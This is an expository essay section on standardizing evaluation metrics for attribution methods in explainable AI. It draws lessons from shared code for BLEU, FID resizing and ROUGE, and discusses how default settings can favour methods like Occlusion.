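BEExAI's perturbation for Infidelity is harder to classify. Its documentation and code don't match, which is an error, but the developers could fix it by changing either one. The two fixes would produce different metrics, because one tests small changes and the other tests removing everything at once.

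A reference implementation completely settles conventions, because they only require agreement. It also helps with errors, because other developers can check their results against it. But if the reference code contains an error, every paper that uses it will repeat the error, and comparing their results won't reveal it. If everyone had computed IROF with Quantus before version 0.3.2, the scores would have agreed but been unreliable. When a choice changes what the metric measures, a reference implementation can only pick one option.

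### What shared code did for BLEU

Machine translation had this problem in the 2010s. Its dominant metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. A program first has to split the text into words, and programs differ in how they treat punctuation and compounds.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system for each of twelve language pairs under several common configurations. Scores for the same translations differed by up to 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers reported. No fixed correction could have reconciled the scores, because switching from a popular word splitter to the official script of the field's main conference raised the German–English score from 31.2 to 33.0 but lowered the English–Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0.

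Older systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder, and Post also tested the likely mistake of doing the same to the reference. The placeholders then match each other and count as correct translations, which raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. A reader would have had trouble detecting any of this, because four of the seven influential papers Post examined didn't make their configuration clear.

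Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a small program that does its own word splitting and downloads the reference translations, so users never handle them. It also prints a short string with the settings and version number for researchers to copy into their papers. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores. A similar program for attributions could download the model and images, generate the perturbations, and print the baseline value and patch size next to the score.

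SacreBLEU made BLEU scores comparable, but Post set aside whether BLEU measures translation quality well and acknowledged that it has many weaknesses. Post's experiment covered only one system per language pair, so it doesn't show whether a different shared configuration would have changed which system scores highest.

A shared default can also be wrong for data that its developers didn't have in mind. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) computes BLEU for a sentence written in glosses, which are labels for signs. By default, SacreBLEU separates the asterisk from labels such as "HAMBURG1*" and counts it as a word. Seven of the resulting eleven "words" match the reference, three of them asterisks, and the score is 25.61. Turning off the splitting, as the paper recommends, leaves seven labels, of which four match, and lowers the score to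 10.18.

### FID and ROUGE

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, using features computed by a neural network. A lower FID is better. The network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the code has to resize the images first.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank photos of faces with several software libraries. They used FID to compare each result with the same photos shrunk by the bicubic filter of the Python library PIL. Both sets came from the same photos, so every FID should have been close to 0. They also scored faces generated by StyleGAN2, using the same resizing function for the real and the generated images.

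| Resizing function | Identical real photos | Generated faces, same function for both sets |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no smoothing | 7.43 | 2.68 |

Recent models typically differed by less than 1 on these faces, so mixing two libraries could hide real progress. Using one function throughout removes most of the discrepancy. Any of the five functions would be suitable if resizing were purely a convention.

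But the crudest resizing function now gives the best score. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that careful resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated images. They also found that the choice of function can change which model, or which stage of training, scores best.

Parmar and colleagues used signal processing theory to settle how images should be resized. A program should blur an image before shrinking it, and blur it more the more it shrinks, because fine detail otherwise turns into false patterns. The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions used a filter of the same width for images of every size, so their resizing is closer to an error than to a convention. Parmar and colleagues released reference code that corrects it.

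"On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" states that it doesn't try to determine whether FID is the best metric. Correct resizing also doesn't protect FID from manipulation. For a model trained on JPEG images, compressing the generated images improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48 without any change to the model.

Grusky (2023) documented faulty reimplementations of ROUGE, which scores summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Shared, correct code can fix those errors, but it can't remove a doubt that Reiter (2022) raised in *why is rouge so popular*. Reiter knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice, and a student project had found it to be a poor predictor. Correct code does make such a study easier to interpret, because a bug can no longer explain a poor result.

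### A default that favors a method

A fixed setting can give one attribution method an advantage. For example, the small random changes in OpenXAI's PGI favor gradients. An image metric can match an attribution method even more closely. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* points out that Region Perturbation does the same thing as the attribution method Occlusion when the patches have the same size and don't overlap.

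Occlusion scores a patch by how much the output drops when the patch is covered, and Region Perturbation scores a removal order higher the faster it lowers the output. If both use the same patches and baseline value, the patch that Occlusion ranks first is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can do better on the metric's first step. If the patches' effects add up, Occlusion's order is also the best possible at every later step. If the effects interact, for instance because two patches show the same object, another method can do better at later steps.

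A four-pixel image shows how much the patch size matters. Suppose the model's output is 6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 8x₃ − 3x₄, where max picks the larger value. If every pixel is 1, the output is 11. Removing x₁ alone changes nothing because x₂ is still 1, but removing both lowers the output by 6.

Covering one pixel at a time gives the attribution (0, 0, 8, −3). Covering the pixels in pairs gives a drop of 6 for the first pair and 5 for the second. Assigning each pixel its pair's value gives (6, 6, 5, 5). The table sums the outputs as the metric removes everything in order, and a lower sum is better.

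| The metric removes | Occlusion with single pixels | Occlusion with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14 | 24 or 35, depending on how the code breaks ties |
| Pairs | 17 | 16 |

Both attributions come from the same method, and each accurately reflects the effect of removing its own patches. Each scores better than the other when the metric uses the same patches it does.

The benchmark results in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* partly fit this account. On images, Occlusion ranked 3rd of 17 methods under Region Perturbation, but 16th under Pixel-Flipping and 15th under Deletion, which can remove scattered pixels. However, Occlusion used overlapping windows of 50 × 50 pixels, while Region Perturbation used patches of 14 × 14 or 18 × 18 pixels and a different baseline value. The claim of an exact match therefore rests on how the two procedures work, and the experiment tests only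 a looser version of it.

Patch size also can't be the whole explanation. Occlusion ranked 2nd under Faithfulness Correlation, even though that metric removes random sets of pixels. Under Region Perturbation itself, Occlusion ranked 14th of 17 on three-dimensional medical images and 6th of 14 on point clouds (objects described by points in space).

Still, a leaderboard that fixes the patch size is likely to have the problem. Suppose it uses black patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the default for Region Perturbation in Quantus. Anyone could submit Occlusion with a black 8 × 8 window and have a good chance of ranking high. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this requires 785 runs of the model, which is practical. Changing the patches to 16 × 16 would only shift the advantage to submissions that use that size.

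Such a submission wouldn't be cheating. Occlusion measures which 8 × 8 patch matters most when it turns black, and that may be what a user wants to know. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Occlusion is more faithful in general. A leaderboard could reduce the risk of this mistake by publishing separate results for several patch sizes and baseline values, and by marking any method that performs the same operation as the metric.

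Seth and Sankarapu warn about two kinds of manipulation. Researchers can adjust a metric's settings until their method looks good, or they can optimize their explanations for a particular metric. Fixing the settings prevents the first but makes the second easier, because researchers know in advance what to optimize for.

### Reasons to prefer one setting

Theory was enough to settle the FID case because people agree that a shrunken image should look like the original. They don't agree on what a missing pixel should look like. Yeh and colleagues proved which attribution gets the best Infidelity score under several perturbations. Their proof helps to predict a bias, but it doesn't establish which perturbation to use.

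Random controls can rule out some settings, but a failed control doesn't show whether the fault lies with the metric or with the methods. ROAR (remove and retrain), a metric Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an example. A model may react to a damaged image only because it has never seen one, so ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions from the whole dataset and retrains the model on what is left. It counts a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the attribution method works well. Many popular methods did no better than removing features at random.

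Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the fault lies in the metric. Removing the features with the highest attributions first leaves those with the most negative ones, which can lie on the object itself. A feature that raises the raw output for the right class can still get a negative attribution for that class's probability if it raises the outputs for other classes more. In one example, the remaining pixels still show the object after 90% of the features are removed, so the retrained model can learn from them. When Cai and colleagues ignored the signs and removed the features with the largest absolute attributions instead, accuracy fell to 6% below the level for random removal. Whether the same kind of attribution passes the random-removal control can therefore depend on whether the metric uses its signs.

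Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the features with the highest attributions, remove the rest and count high accuracy as a good sign. They acknowledge that this changes what the metric tests. Removing the top features tests whether a method finds every feature relevant to the task, while keeping only those features tests whether they influence the model's decisions. Their version is therefore partly a repair and partly a different metric, and a method that does badly on one test could reasonably do well on the other.

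Test cases with known answers are the best way to find errors, but they are less helpful for choosing which question an explanation should answer, because the correct answer often depends on the question. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 4), both (3, 1) and (6, 4) are correct. The first gives how much the output changes per unit of each input, and the second gives how much each term adds to the output. The test's designer has to choose one of them before the test can grade an explanation.

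The choice of test also depends on the user's purpose. An auditor who needs to find everything a model relies on should prefer a test that removes features. A doctor who wants a short list of evidence to check may care more about whether the listed features are enough to produce the model's prediction. The guidelines for Quantus describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features and, after retraining, switches to the other. An explanation that changes to match is faithful to both models, which is what the auditor needs. A scientist who wants to learn about the disease behind the data might find it misleading, since both features carry nearly the same information.

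But a purpose rarely determines every setting. The auditor can decide to remove features and keep their signs, but the purpose of an audit doesn't determine whether a patch should be 8 or 10 pixels wide. Practical limits can narrow the choice further. Full retraining is slow, so Cai and colleagues also propose updating only the model's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which is about 100 times faster. Any settings still open after that have to be chosen by convention.

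### In defense of an arbitrary choice

An arbitrary standard can be valuable because everyone uses it. Post gives the example of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Scoring them involves many small choices, such as whether to count punctuation and whether to treat two similar labels as equal. Parsing researchers adopted a shared program, evalb, with a file that specifies these choices. Their results remained comparable for almost thirty years without anyone having to believe that every choice was the best one.

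A fixed choice also limits researchers' ability to pick settings that favor their own method. A researcher who was free to choose among the 320 settings in the Quantus notebook, and reported only one, could make any of the four attribution methods rank first.

Shared settings also make faults easier to find. If hundreds of papers used the same black 8 × 8 patches, one study of how these patches favor Occlusion would help readers interpret all those papers. Papers that each chose their own patch size, blur and random seed would need separate studies, and most would never get one. For FID, a few widely used libraries did the resizing, so one paper could examine them all.

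This is a good argument for having a standard, but it has limits. Finding a fault doesn't fix it. For example, OpenXAI's leaderboards still display scores from 2022 that a revised paper has replaced. The parsing example also concerns mostly small details, whereas the baseline value affects every feature that a metric removes. A whole field could spend years improving methods that happen to suit a convention that broad.

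A standard could fix one default for comparison and also require results under a few alternatives, so that readers can see whether the winner changes. When a new kind of data needs different settings, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* offers a useful precedent. It started from recommended values and adjusted a metric's settings only if the metric's scores were bunched together or barely separated the methods. It made all these adjustments before ranking anything. This follows Quantus' advice to adapt the settings without letting researchers pick a winner. The procedure isn't entirely neutral, since a setting that separates the methods well may do so for the wrong reason, but other researchers can repeat and check it.

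### Formal standards

Laws may increase the demand for an official standard. Seth and Sankarapu cite Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent, and argue that regulators will need standardized metrics to judge explanations. In 2025, they wrote that such metrics were missing. A year later, Gipiškis and Kurasova wrote that they knew of no documentation standard specifically for metrics of this kind. Their statement carries some weight because Gipiškis is affiliated with the AI Standards Lab as well as Vilnius University, but it concerns how researchers document metrics, not which formulas a standard might include.

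A standards body could publish small models with known scores, so that developers can test their code for errors. It could also set conventions for names, the direction of each score and the settings that a report must include. Neither step requires choosing a best metric, and together they would have prevented many of the differences between today's toolkits.

A required passing score would be much riskier. An Infidelity limit, like CrucibleXAI's fixed grades, would depend on the units of the model's output. Companies would also have a strong reason to choose whichever explanation method suits the fixed settings, whether or not it helps the people who receive the explanations. A standard that set limits would have to define separate versions of the metric, such as one for removing a feature and one for changing it slightly, and state what each is for.
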